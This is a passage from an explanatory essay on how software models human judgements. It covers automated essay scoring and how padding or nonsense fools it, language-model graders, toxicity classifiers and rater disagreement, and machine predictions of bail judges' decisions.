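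Bennett and Ben-Simon also had experts judge large disagreements between the software and the grader. For each question, they picked 60 responses on which the score produced with a committee's weights differed from the grader's by at least two points. They showed that committee both scores without saying which was which, and the experts could choose either or give their own. Committee 2's average scores correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the grader's, but at only 0.28 and 0.36 with the scores produced with its own weights. The main problem was therefore the features the software measured, which changing the weights could not fix. For some responses on which the experts sided with the grader, they noted that the pupil had merely copied or restated the question.

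### Nonsense, padding and changes of topic

In ordinary essays, a proxy and the quality it stands for usually occur together, so critics wrote essays that had one without the other. ETS itself sponsored one such test, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), which looked for ways the program could misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. Later reviews of this work report that repeating whole paragraphs raised scores, as did adding phrases such as "on the other hand".

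Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a program that writes nonsense. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, he says he did so to demonstrate that students could get a high score from any of several scoring engines by putting the right proxies into an incoherent paper. No human grader who valued a coherent argument would give such a paper a high score, so these engines could not have been measuring coherence in any useful sense.

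ETS responded with warning flags. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of the program could identify the kind of essay that had fooled it, and in 2018 other ETS researchers described a flag for essays produced by Perelman's generator. A flag is a practical defence because it can send a suspicious essay to a person, but it doesn't change what the score measures in unflagged essays.

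Fine-tuned language models take word order into account, but they can still give padded essays higher scores. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) tested one such model and found that duplicating text raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, as reported in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026).

Walsh and Ivan ran similar tests on a newer system at Acuity Insights, where they work. Students read about a workplace or college conflict and write a short answer on how to handle it. Language models from the GPT-5 series judge whether the answer shows particular features of skills such as collaboration, and a regression fitted to human ratings combines those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for 545 answers before and after various changes.

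| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Name the skill that the question tests | 3.09 |
| Restate the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Pair it with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Pair it with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77 percent longer on average without changing their score, so this system does not seem to reward length. The stock sentence raised scores slightly. Off-topic answers scored much lower, but those about the right skill still averaged well above the minimum, apparently because they showed signs of the skill even though they didn't address the situation.

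Spelling also had almost no effect on the system's scores. Randomly changing 30 percent of the characters lowered the average only to 2.98. The company wants this, because the test isn't meant to measure spelling. However, Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier experiment in which spelling errors greatly affected trained raters' scores. If the company's own raters react the same way, the software follows the rubric better than they do but is a less accurate model of them.

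Changing the essay question is a milder test, since the essays are genuine but the words that went with high scores on the old question may no longer do so. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which kappa was 0.225 lower when the model scored essays on a question it had not been trained on. Bennett and Ben-Simon saw no such drop when they applied e-rater's weights to four new questions, but they had given the program 100 graded essays per question so it could learn the new vocabulary.

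### When proxies are good enough

The best defence of proxies is that they only have to correlate with good writing among the essays the software will score. Page argued that graders disagree and writers are inconsistent, so even an approximate method can be useful. This is persuasive when writers have no reason to tailor their essays to the software. Bennett and Ben-Simon, for example, used essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which reports how groups of American pupils are doing and gives no individual grades, so a pupil would gain nothing by padding an essay.

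The defence is weaker when the score decides who passes, because students and their teachers then have a reason to find out what the software rewards. As the earlier arithmetic showed, padding can destroy the correlation between length and accuracy while the grader's criteria stay the same. Powers and colleagues noted in 2000 that using one scoring model for every question could make coaching easier, since a trick that worked on one question would work on all of them. It helps somewhat to have a person read every essay too. In 2000, the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, gave each essay one human score and one from e-rater. In Texas, the scoring engine may be the only scorer for up to three quarters of answers.

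Proxies can also be unfair when nobody is trying to exploit them. Software whose scores correlate with graders' scores across thousands of essays can still underrate a pupil who makes a good argument in short, plain words. Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that closely replicating graders' scores is not enough to justify the software. It may be enough for estimating a school's average, but a pupil who wants to improve needs to know about the trins, the intrinsic qualities of writing that the proxies stand in for.

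### Language models as graders

Fine-tuned language models also learn from graders' scores, so they can pick up anything in the text that predicts those scores. The best published models easily pass the 0.70 threshold on the ASAP essays.

A prompted language model, by contrast, receives the essay and usually a rubric, often without any of the graders' past scores. The criteria are therefore written down in advance, but whether the model applies them is an open question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies of generative language models such as GPT-4, from January 2022 to August 2025. Some of the studies also fine-tuned their models. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most studies reporting values above 0.30 but many below 0.70. In studies that reported correlations instead, the values ranged from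 0.05 to 0.91.

Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the studies differed too much, and some reported only their best result. Within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. Agreement tended to be higher with detailed rubrics and sample essays, though nobody had tested this systematically across the studies. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) finds that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

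Giving a model the graders' rubric doesn't guarantee that it will distinguish between essays as they do. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, gave five models 67 psychology projects by Italian students and the four criteria that the graders had used. The graders' totals averaged 26.3 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Claude 3.5's totals averaged 29.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it gave nearly everyone almost full marks. A DeepSeek model averaged 26.8, close to the graders' average, but its scores had almost no correlation with theirs. The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from the models, because the university kept no record of how well its two graders agreed with each other.

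Rubrics seem to work better when there is a correct answer to compare with. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of inexpensive language models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade one another's answers. The answer being graded explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and the model grading it explained 0.2 percent. Lin found no evidence that the models preferred longer answers. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from including the official answer, which an argumentative essay doesn't have. The figures measure how consistently the models grade, not whether a teacher would give the same marks.

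In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested more directly whether models score essays on the criteria in the rubric. They used 25 small language models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The essays came from an English test for Taiwanese college students, with up to four criteria per task, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. Another language model rewrote 26 good essays, making each worse on one criterion at a time. Two trained raters then compared each of the 104 damaged versions with its original, and both identified the intended criterion every time.

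Huang and colleagues recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed an original essay and its damaged version. They used the average difference between the two sets of numbers as a "direction" for each criterion, and for the longer tasks these directions were partly distinct. They then added a direction while the model was scoring a damaged essay to see whether the score rose. If the model scored grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should have raised the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction.

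Adding the matching direction usually raised the score, but only by 0.007 points more than adding another criterion's direction, or about 2 percent of the effect. The result was similar for the seven models whose scores correlated at 0.6 or higher with human scores. A model can therefore contain information about separate criteria and agree moderately well with graders without using the criteria separately. However, these were small models whose scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores, and models that have learned to follow a rubric might behave differently.

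Graders may not judge the criteria separately either. The two raters recognised damaged grammar when they knew that the damage affected one criterion, but a grader who sees only the damaged essay may also mark down its vocabulary. The essays had only overall human scores, so Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were failing to make distinctions that graders make or reproducing the graders' own halo effect. Having graders score the original and damaged essays on every criterion, without telling them which essays had been altered, would help to answer this question.

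## Moderating online comments: conversation context and raters who disagree

Essay graders read the whole essay, but the people whose ratings train software to detect abusive comments usually read a single comment without the conversation around it. The training data also rarely record who these raters were.

The best-known program of this kind is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. More than 1,000 partners have used the service, including the New York Times, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last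 day and offers users no help in moving to another tool.

### From votes to a score

Perspective grew out of work on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd-workers to check 115,737 comments for personal attacks. At least ten people labelled each comment. In a random sample, only 0.9 percent of comments contained an attack according to most of their raters. The researchers therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9 percent of those contained an attack by the same measure.

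They trained some models on the majority's answer and others on the share of raters who saw an attack. If seven raters out of ten did, the second kind of model had a target of 0.7. For a share s and a prediction p, the cross-entropy loss is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

Its slope is (p − s) / [p(1 − p)], which is zero when p = s, so the model does best by predicting the share itself. Training on shares raised the best model's rank correlation with the raters' shares from 0.59 to 0.68. It also made the model slightly better at predicting the majority's answer, probably because a majority label treats a six-to-four vote the same as a unanimous one. (This is the Wikipedia program that Resnick and colleagues later found to be worth 4.24 raters.)

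Perspective's labels come from the same kind of vote. According to ModsysML, a software project that reproduces Jigsaw's documentation, 3 to 10 raters label each comment. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version trained on 38 million labelled records in many languages.

Perspective API's documentation suggests that nine out of ten people would call a comment with a score of 0.9 toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) disputes this because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. Suppose 90 percent of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a site where only 1 percent of comments are toxic, the odds would be 99 times lower, or 1 to 11. About 8 percent of the comments with that score would then be toxic, assuming that toxic and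 harmless comments are otherwise like those in the dataset.

The raters' criteria also differed from the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues note that the definition requires a comment to be both rude (or disrespectful or unreasonable) and likely to drive someone away, while the raters' instructions accepted either. The model also learned proxies that were not in those instructions. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw says this happened because words for frequently targeted groups are over-represented in the abusive comments used to train the model.

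The model's own criteria also changed when Jigsaw retrained it, and Jigsaw didn't publish a list of the changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, the number it labelled toxic fell by 49 percent.

### Adding the conversation

"Keep the hell out" may seem hostile on its own, but it looks different as a reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", an example from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021).

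Perspective's raters didn't see the earlier comment either, so giving it to the model shouldn't help predict their votes. But moderators who follow a discussion do see it, and a model of their decisions would need it. Testing whether the earlier comment helps therefore requires ratings from people who saw the conversation.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) collected toxicity ratings for 250 Wikipedia comments. Three people judged each comment alone, and three others also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. With context, the majority label changed for 13 comments (5.2 percent): nine became toxic and four became non-toxic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, nine or more of the 13 would be towards toxic about 13 percent of the time. The researchers also had raters label 10,000 comments with context and a different 10,000 without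 it. Raters labelled 1.5 percent toxic with context and 0.6 percent without, which is better evidence that context made them judge Wikipedia comments more harshly.

Xenos and colleagues used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a former commenting service for news sites. Ten people had already rated each comment alone, and five new raters saw it with the previous comment. The yes-or-no toxicity label changed for 5.3 percent of comments. The share of raters who called the comment toxic changed for 33.9 percent of comments, falling for 24.3 percent and rising for 9.6 percent. They describe this as consistent with the earlier study, although most of the changes went in the opposite direction.

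Part of this change comes from comparing ten raters with five. Suppose every rater has a 10 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without context. The share of raters who call it toxic will differ between the two panels 73 percent of the time. The smaller panel is more likely to have nobody who calls the comment toxic, so its share will be lower 41 percent of the time and higher 32 percent of the time. Context may well have made raters more lenient on the news sites, but the raw counts exaggerate how often it did.

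In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same group of raters labelled tweets without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12 percent of the tweets. Some changes corrected mistakes from the first round or introduced new ones, and some tweets were so unclear that the raters' choice was arbitrary. Context must therefore have changed fewer than 12 percent of the labels.

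### Why classifiers gained so little

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether classifiers predict in-context ratings better when they also receive the previous comment. They measured how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50 percent of the time by guessing. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 73 to 76 percent without the previous comment and 73 to 75 percent with it. Perspective went from 79 to 82 percent when the researchers joined the two comments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

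This is consistent with the finding that context changes people's ratings. If context changes one label in twenty, even a classifier that used it perfectly would get at most about 5 percent more labels right. A classifier that got half of those cases right would gain 2.5 percent. The experiment's standard errors were between 1 and 4 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

The training data also included few toxic comments, only about 90 of the roughly 6,000 rated in context, and each test set had about 30. That is too few for a model to learn when context turns a seemingly harmless reply into an insult. The experiment shows that context is hard to use with a small random sample, but it doesn't show how much a larger sample would help.

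Xenos and colleagues looked separately at comments whose toxic share changed by at least 20 percentage points in context. For these, adding the previous comment to the text did reduce Perspective's error. But most of them had become less toxic, and adding ordinary text to a rude sentence may lower its score just by diluting the rude words. The error may therefore have fallen without Perspective making sensible use of the conversation.

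They also trained a model to find comments that raters would judge differently in context. Of the 250 comments it picked, 39.6 percent met their test for context sensitivity, compared with 17.2 percent of 250 random ones. A site could use such a model to decide when a moderator needs to read the thread, or to collect better training data.

A moderator may know much more than the previous comment. A slur can be an attack when it comes from a stranger but friendly between members of the group it refers to, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective flagged such reclaimed slurs too often. Giving the model the entire thread would still not reveal the relationship between the speakers.

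### Who is rating

People who see the same text also disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* analyses 17,280 people's ratings of 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. If other raters called a comment toxic 40 percent of the time, LGBTQ+ raters would do so 52 percent of the time. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being abused online, perhaps because they had become used to it. No single trait or experience accounted for the ratings. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, which varied context together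 with raters' gender, age and politics, also found that the balance of toxic and non-toxic ratings could differ greatly between groups.

Raters' beliefs can raise or lower their toxicity ratings, depending on the comment. People with more racist beliefs tend to rate anti-Black comments as less toxic than others do, but posts in African American English as more toxic. A classifier trained on pooled votes can learn to rate posts in that dialect as more toxic, and classifiers do wrongly flag such posts.

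Much of the disagreement may simply come from some raters being stricter than others. Tuning Perspective to each person made it 86 percent more accurate on average. According to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), even shifting the model's scores by a fixed amount for each rater makes its predictions far more accurate. This shift leaves the comments in the same order, so it can capture how strict a rater is but not which comments they find worse than other raters do.

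### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues built a model that predicts the ratings of each of the same 17,280 people separately. It combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of program used to recommend films. That program learns a list of numbers for each rater from their past ratings, and another for each group they belong to, such as their gender or political affiliation. The model can predict how any of these raters would rate a comment none of them has seen.

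The site's operator specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people, including six women and four Black people. The program randomly draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also reports how often the juries would have disagreed with one another.

The table gives the average error in predicting one person's rating, in points on the scale from 0 to 4.

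| Information besides the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (standard classifier) | 0.90 |
| The rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The rater's groups and past ratings | 0.61 |

Group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The standard classifier was much worse for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

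About two thirds of the original error remains. Some of it is unavoidable, because raters had to give whole numbers and the best prediction often falls between two of them. Many raters had labelled only about 20 comments, which gives little evidence of their habits. The rest could be noise or lasting differences that the model missed. For someone who has rated nothing, the model can use only their groups, so its error would probably be closer to 0.81.

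Predictions for whole juries were more accurate. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the model missed the average rating by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the model's errors for the ten raters had been independent, averaging would have reduced the error of 0.61 for individual raters to about 0.61/√10 ≈ 0.19. The model therefore seems to make some errors in the same direction across the whole jury, as it would if it misread the comment.

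Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members, on average, as the mix of raters behind the standard classifier. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. A site can't tell from accuracy figures whether those changes are improvements, because that depends on whose judgement it wants to follow.

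### Predicting the whole vote

A site may want to know how divided people would be before it chooses whose view to follow. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict disagreement. The teams could predict the spread of votes on each item, each rater's answer, or both. The 2023 edition covered hate speech and misogyny, but the four datasets in 2025 dealt with less heated questions.

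For the two datasets with rating scales, the organisers scored the predicted spreads by Wasserstein distance. For irony they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each answer. If 70 percent of raters say yes and a system predicts 50 percent, the shares of yes and no are each off by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. The organisers adapted this measure for the last dataset, where raters could choose several answers. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, which penalises even a perfect prediction when the vote is split.

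The table's baseline makes the same prediction for every item, and lower figures are better. The errors for individual raters are the share of wrong answers or, for the two rating scales, the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings as a fraction of the scale.

| What people judged | Items | Ratings per item | Spread of votes: baseline | Spread of votes: best | Individual raters: baseline | Individual raters: best |
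|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 4–6 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Whether a reply is ironic | 18,778 | 2–21 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 | 3.23 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Whether one text supports or contradicts another | 500 | 1–6 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The irony results look poor, but a typical reply had only about five votes. If exactly half of all people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicts 50 percent is right about the population. But five voters can't split evenly, and the system's average Manhattan distance from the votes of five random people would still be 0.375. A system can get below that only by predicting how those particular five people will vote.

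The three best systems overall predicted individual raters' answers, then combined those predictions to estimate the spread across raters. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model given as many of the rater's past answers as would fit in its input. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also gave a language model examples of each rater's answers.

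The large gains on the last two datasets should be interpreted with more caution. The same four people rated all the items, so the systems had plenty of evidence about each rater. The raters also explained their answers in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations. If a system received the explanation for the answer it had to predict, its score overstates how well it would do on a new item. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well the systems predict raters they hadn't seen before.

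### Criteria or correlates

Adding contextual variables such as a rater's age or gender can improve a model's predictions without revealing the criteria the rater used. In the competition, raters' past answers greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions, while their demographic details made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did improve another team's predictions, but its model was smaller and didn't receive past answers as examples. Demographic details may therefore serve mainly as a rough substitute for knowing how someone rates.

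Even a strong link between a trait and the ratings can have two explanations. In the invented example below, group B calls 52 percent of comments toxic and group A calls 40 percent, which roughly matches the odds ratio of 1.64.

| Type of comment (equally common) | Group A | Group B, if stricter | Group B, if its criteria differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults about politics | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| Insults about sexual orientation | 40% | 52% | 64% |

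Group B may object to the same things as group A but have a lower threshold, or it may give extra weight to one kind of insult. A model that includes only group membership fits both cases with the same number. To distinguish them, the model has to let the effect of group membership depend on what the comment is about.

Patterns of that kind are the best evidence that raters differ in their criteria and not only in their strictness. Greater strictness would raise a person's ratings of every sort of comment, so it can't explain why people with more racist beliefs rate African American English more harshly and anti-Black comments more leniently. They must be responding differently to something in the comments. The finding also uses a measure of raters' beliefs, which are closer to a reason for a rating than age or gender.

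It still doesn't show whether the raters differ in values or in knowledge. Someone who misses a coded insult will rate the comment as harmless, and so will someone who understands it and doesn't mind. Gordon and colleagues give knowledge as one reason to choose a jury carefully, since LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments. If the raters differ mainly in knowledge, explaining the insult to all of them should bring their ratings closer together, and the choice of jury would matter less. If they differ mainly in values, their ratings would still differ after the explanation, and the site would still have to choose whose objections count.

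## Bail judges and what they see in court

American police make more than 10 million arrests a year, and soon after each arrest a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has a file with the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, but also sees the defendant and may hear from the police, the lawyers and sometimes the family. Researchers who model these decisions usually have only the file, because nobody records much of what happens at the hearing.

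The law requires bail judges to predict what defendants will do if released. During the years covered by the best-known study, judges in New York State were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Judges in many other places were also supposed to consider the risk of another crime. Researchers can therefore compare judges' decisions with what defendants later did, much as Goldberg compared clinicians' ratings with hospital diagnoses. This is possible only for defendants who were released before trial.

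### Two models of the same hearings

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They built two tree ensembles for different purposes, both using only information from the defendant's file.

The first model predicts the chance that a defendant will miss a court date if released, not what a judge will decide. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants in its riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed a court date, compared with about 15 percent of all released defendants.

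The second model, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the predicted judge, estimates the chance that a judge would detain someone with that file. Its training data include the judges' decisions but not who later missed court, so it can rank defendants by risk only as well as the judges' own use of the file allows.

Comparing the two models shows that judges used the file itself poorly. Nearly all defendants with a low predicted risk had a low predicted chance of detention. Among those with a high predicted risk, the predicted chance of detention varied widely depending on what was in their files. Moods and impressions in the courtroom are unlikely to explain this variation, since they should mostly average out of the predictions.

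### Selective labels

Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example of data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) are recorded. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model trained on them may be wrong about the detained ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with gang tattoos, which a judge might notice but which might not be in the file. Suppose 30 of 100 young defendants have one, and judges detain all 30. Of the 70 they release, 10 percent miss a court date. If 60 percent of the tattooed defendants would have missed one too, releasing all 100 would lead to 7 + 18 = 25 missed dates. Someone who assumed the detained defendants were like the released ones would expect only 10.

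This matters most for a policy that would release people whom judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated one by ranking all defendants by predicted risk and releasing the safest 73.6 percent, the same share as the judges did. For defendants whom the judges had detained, they assumed the same behaviour as that of released defendants with similar files. The number of missed court dates fell by about a quarter. Alternatively, the simulated policy could keep that number the same and detain about 42 percent fewer people. (The journal version, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), puts the two reductions at 24.7 and 41.9 percent.)

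They then made the least favourable assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have detained would have missed court. The fall in missed dates was still 58 percent as large as before, and the fall in detention was 44 percent as large. Hidden information could therefore shrink the benefits considerably, but even perfect hidden information would not remove them.

### Testing the predicted judge

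A policy that only detains more people doesn't have this problem, because its effects depend on defendants whom judges released and whose behaviour is therefore on record. Kleinberg and colleagues used such policies to compare the predicted judge with real ones.

They first divided the judges into five groups by leniency. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse, on the same weekday and in the same year get similar defendants. A stricter group's results therefore show what happens when judges detain more people from much the same population.

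Next, they simulated detaining some of the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, starting with those the predicted judge was most likely to detain. They stopped once they had matched either a stricter group's detention rate or its reduction in missed court dates. The table shows the results for the second most lenient group, with all changes measured from the most lenient group.

| Who chose the extra people to detain | Increase in detention rate | Fall in missed court dates |
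|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Predicted judge, for the same fall | 4.7 points | 9.9% |
| Predicted judge, for the same detention | 6.6 points | 13.4% |

The predicted judge prevented as many missed court dates with 29 percent less additional detention. This was roughly half the improvement achieved by choosing whom to detain by the first model's predicted risk. The predicted judge reproduces the judges' poor use of the file, which may be why it did no better.

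The stricter judges could have reached their higher detention rate by taking all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. So they weren't simply applying the lenient judges' standard with a lower threshold for detention.

### What the hidden information was worth

A model that predicted judges' bail decisions made better decisions than the judges themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever led judges to depart from the predictions "create[s] noise, not signal". They suggest that it might be a judge's mood, or something striking about the case that gets too much weight, such as the defendant's appearance. Economists often assume instead that a judge who departs from a model's prediction has information that the model lacks, which would mean that the model should make worse decisions than the judge.

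Kleinberg and colleagues raise the objection that the predicted judge may have done well by averaging the opinions of the many judges it learned from. Goldberg's composite of 29 clinicians beat the typical clinician for a similar reason. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a separate model to each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. When they used each model in turn to choose whom to detain, every one did better than the real judges.

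The check shows that the result doesn't depend on combining different people's opinions. But a model of one judge still averages over thousands of that judge's own decisions, as did the laboratory models that outperformed their judges. A judge who was merely inconsistent, and learned nothing in court, whether useful or misleading, would also do worse than such a model.

The judge could even be using the hidden information well. As with Meehl's clinicians, departures from a model can be informative, but inconsistency can do enough harm to outweigh their benefit. The test therefore doesn't show that judges learn nothing useful in court. If they do learn something useful, making them more consistent while still letting them use it would lead to better decisions than either the judges or the model make now.

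Kleinberg and colleagues also looked more directly for useful information that judges have but the files lack. If the most lenient judges were especially good at spotting bad risks in person, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar files whom other judges released. They were no safer, and a model fitted to the defendants released by the lenient judges accurately predicted the behaviour of those released by other judges.

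The same judge releases more people in some courthouses and on some days than on others, which allows another check. If the defendants in those places and on those days look more reliable in person, they should miss fewer court dates than predicted from their files. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference. This evidence is weaker, because if the judge also lowered the standard on those days, releasing riskier people could hide the difference.

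### Aims that the data do not record

So far, the only measure of a good decision has been whether the defendant came back to court. A judge may care about other things, and a model that beats the judge on one aim may do worse on the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias.

The most obvious candidate is public safety, which New York judges may have considered even though state law barred them from doing so. However, the defendants most likely to miss court also posed a danger to the public. Among the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, about 63 percent of those whom judges released were arrested again, and 4.8 percent were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. In the simulation that ranked all defendants by their risk of missing court, arrests for those three crimes fell by 13.3 percent with no increase in detention.

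Judges might also accept more missed court dates to avoid jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. These groups made up 88.9 percent of the defendants the judges detained and 90.1 percent of those detained under the simulated policy. But when Kleinberg and colleagues capped the number detained from each group at the number the judges had detained, the policy prevented almost as many missed dates as it had without the cap. A wish to limit racial disparities therefore can't explain much of the judges' poorer results.

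Judges may have meant to detain some of these people but set bail too low because they underestimated what the defendants could pay, rather than how risky they were. That can't be the whole explanation, because among defendants released without any bail, the riskiest 1 percent missed court 59.2 percent of the time.

Other aims are harder to rule out because New York's data don't include defendants' jobs or families. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which researchers randomly gave half of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges then followed the guidelines more often in their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who had already been balancing all their aims correctly would have had no reason to change. But the judges may have followed the guidelines because they were expected to, or because it protected them from blame if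 a released defendant caused trouble.

Omitted payoffs also affect what we can learn about criteria from the predicted judge. Suppose a judge sees a defendant's small children in court and releases her, knowing that she may not come back. The file doesn't mention the children, so the release departs from the prediction, and it will probably increase missed court dates. In the test, the judge's mercy would count as noise, even though the judge shows it deliberately and consistently.

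### Finding mistakes without knowing the judge's aims

Rambachan proposes identifying some mistakes by looking for decisions that no single standard of risk could justify. This doesn't require deciding how much a judge should mind a missed court date, or knowing what the judge saw.

Consider two groups of defendants, those who have missed court before and those who haven't. If this history affects only the judge's forecast, as economists often assume, the judge should apply the same bar to both groups. Everyone released should have a risk below the bar, and everyone detained should have a risk above it, given all that the judge knows. The same must be true of averages, so if the judge's beliefs are accurate,

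average risk of those released in one group ≤ bar ≤ average risk of those detained in the other

This comparison holds even if the judge has information the model lacks. That information may help the judge decide which defendants are above or below the risk threshold, but the average of several risks below the threshold must also be below it.

Suppose that 50 percent of the released defendants with a history of missing court miss it again. The bar must then be at least 50 percent. The judge also detains 20 percent of defendants with no such history, so by the same bar at least half of those detainees would have missed court if released. Nobody can observe that share directly, but the decisions of a more lenient judge put a limit on it.

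Say that the first judge releases 80 percent of the defendants with no history, of whom 10 percent miss court. A more lenient judge with similar cases releases 95 percent, of whom 12 percent do. Even if all the remaining 5 percent would have missed court, the rate for the whole group could be at most

0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.164

The first judge's released defendants account for 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 of this, which leaves at most 0.084 for the 20 percent in jail. Their risk is therefore at most 0.084/0.20 = 42 percent. No bar can be both above 50 percent and below 42 percent, so the judge must have misjudged some defendants' risk, whatever the judge saw in court.

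In the 2024 published version of his paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes of this kind, given the defendants' recorded characteristics. The figure is a minimum because a judge's mistakes can be too small to produce a contradiction, so the other 80 percent don't necessarily predict accurately.

The conclusion depends on the judge applying the same standard to all the groups compared. A judge who thinks that people with a history of missing court deserve another chance, whatever their risk, breaks this assumption. So does the merciful judge, because seeing the children changes her preferences rather than her predictions. The method requires less information about what happened in court than the predicted judge does, but researchers must still decide which cues could affect a judge's preferences.

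### Adding the defendant's face

A more direct way to learn about hidden information is to record some of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), two of Kleinberg's co-authors, did this with the defendant's appearance in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They added the defendant's mug shot to the file in 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The police take the photograph shortly before the hearing, so it should be close to what the judge sees.

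They modelled judges' decisions with a tree ensemble for the file and a neural network for the photograph, then combined the two predictions in a weighted average. The combined model gave a random detained defendant a higher chance of detention than a random released one 78 percent of the time. With the photograph alone, the figure was 62.5 percent. Since guessing would achieve 50 percent, the face on its own accounts for

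(62.5 − 50) / (78 − 50) ≈ 45 percent

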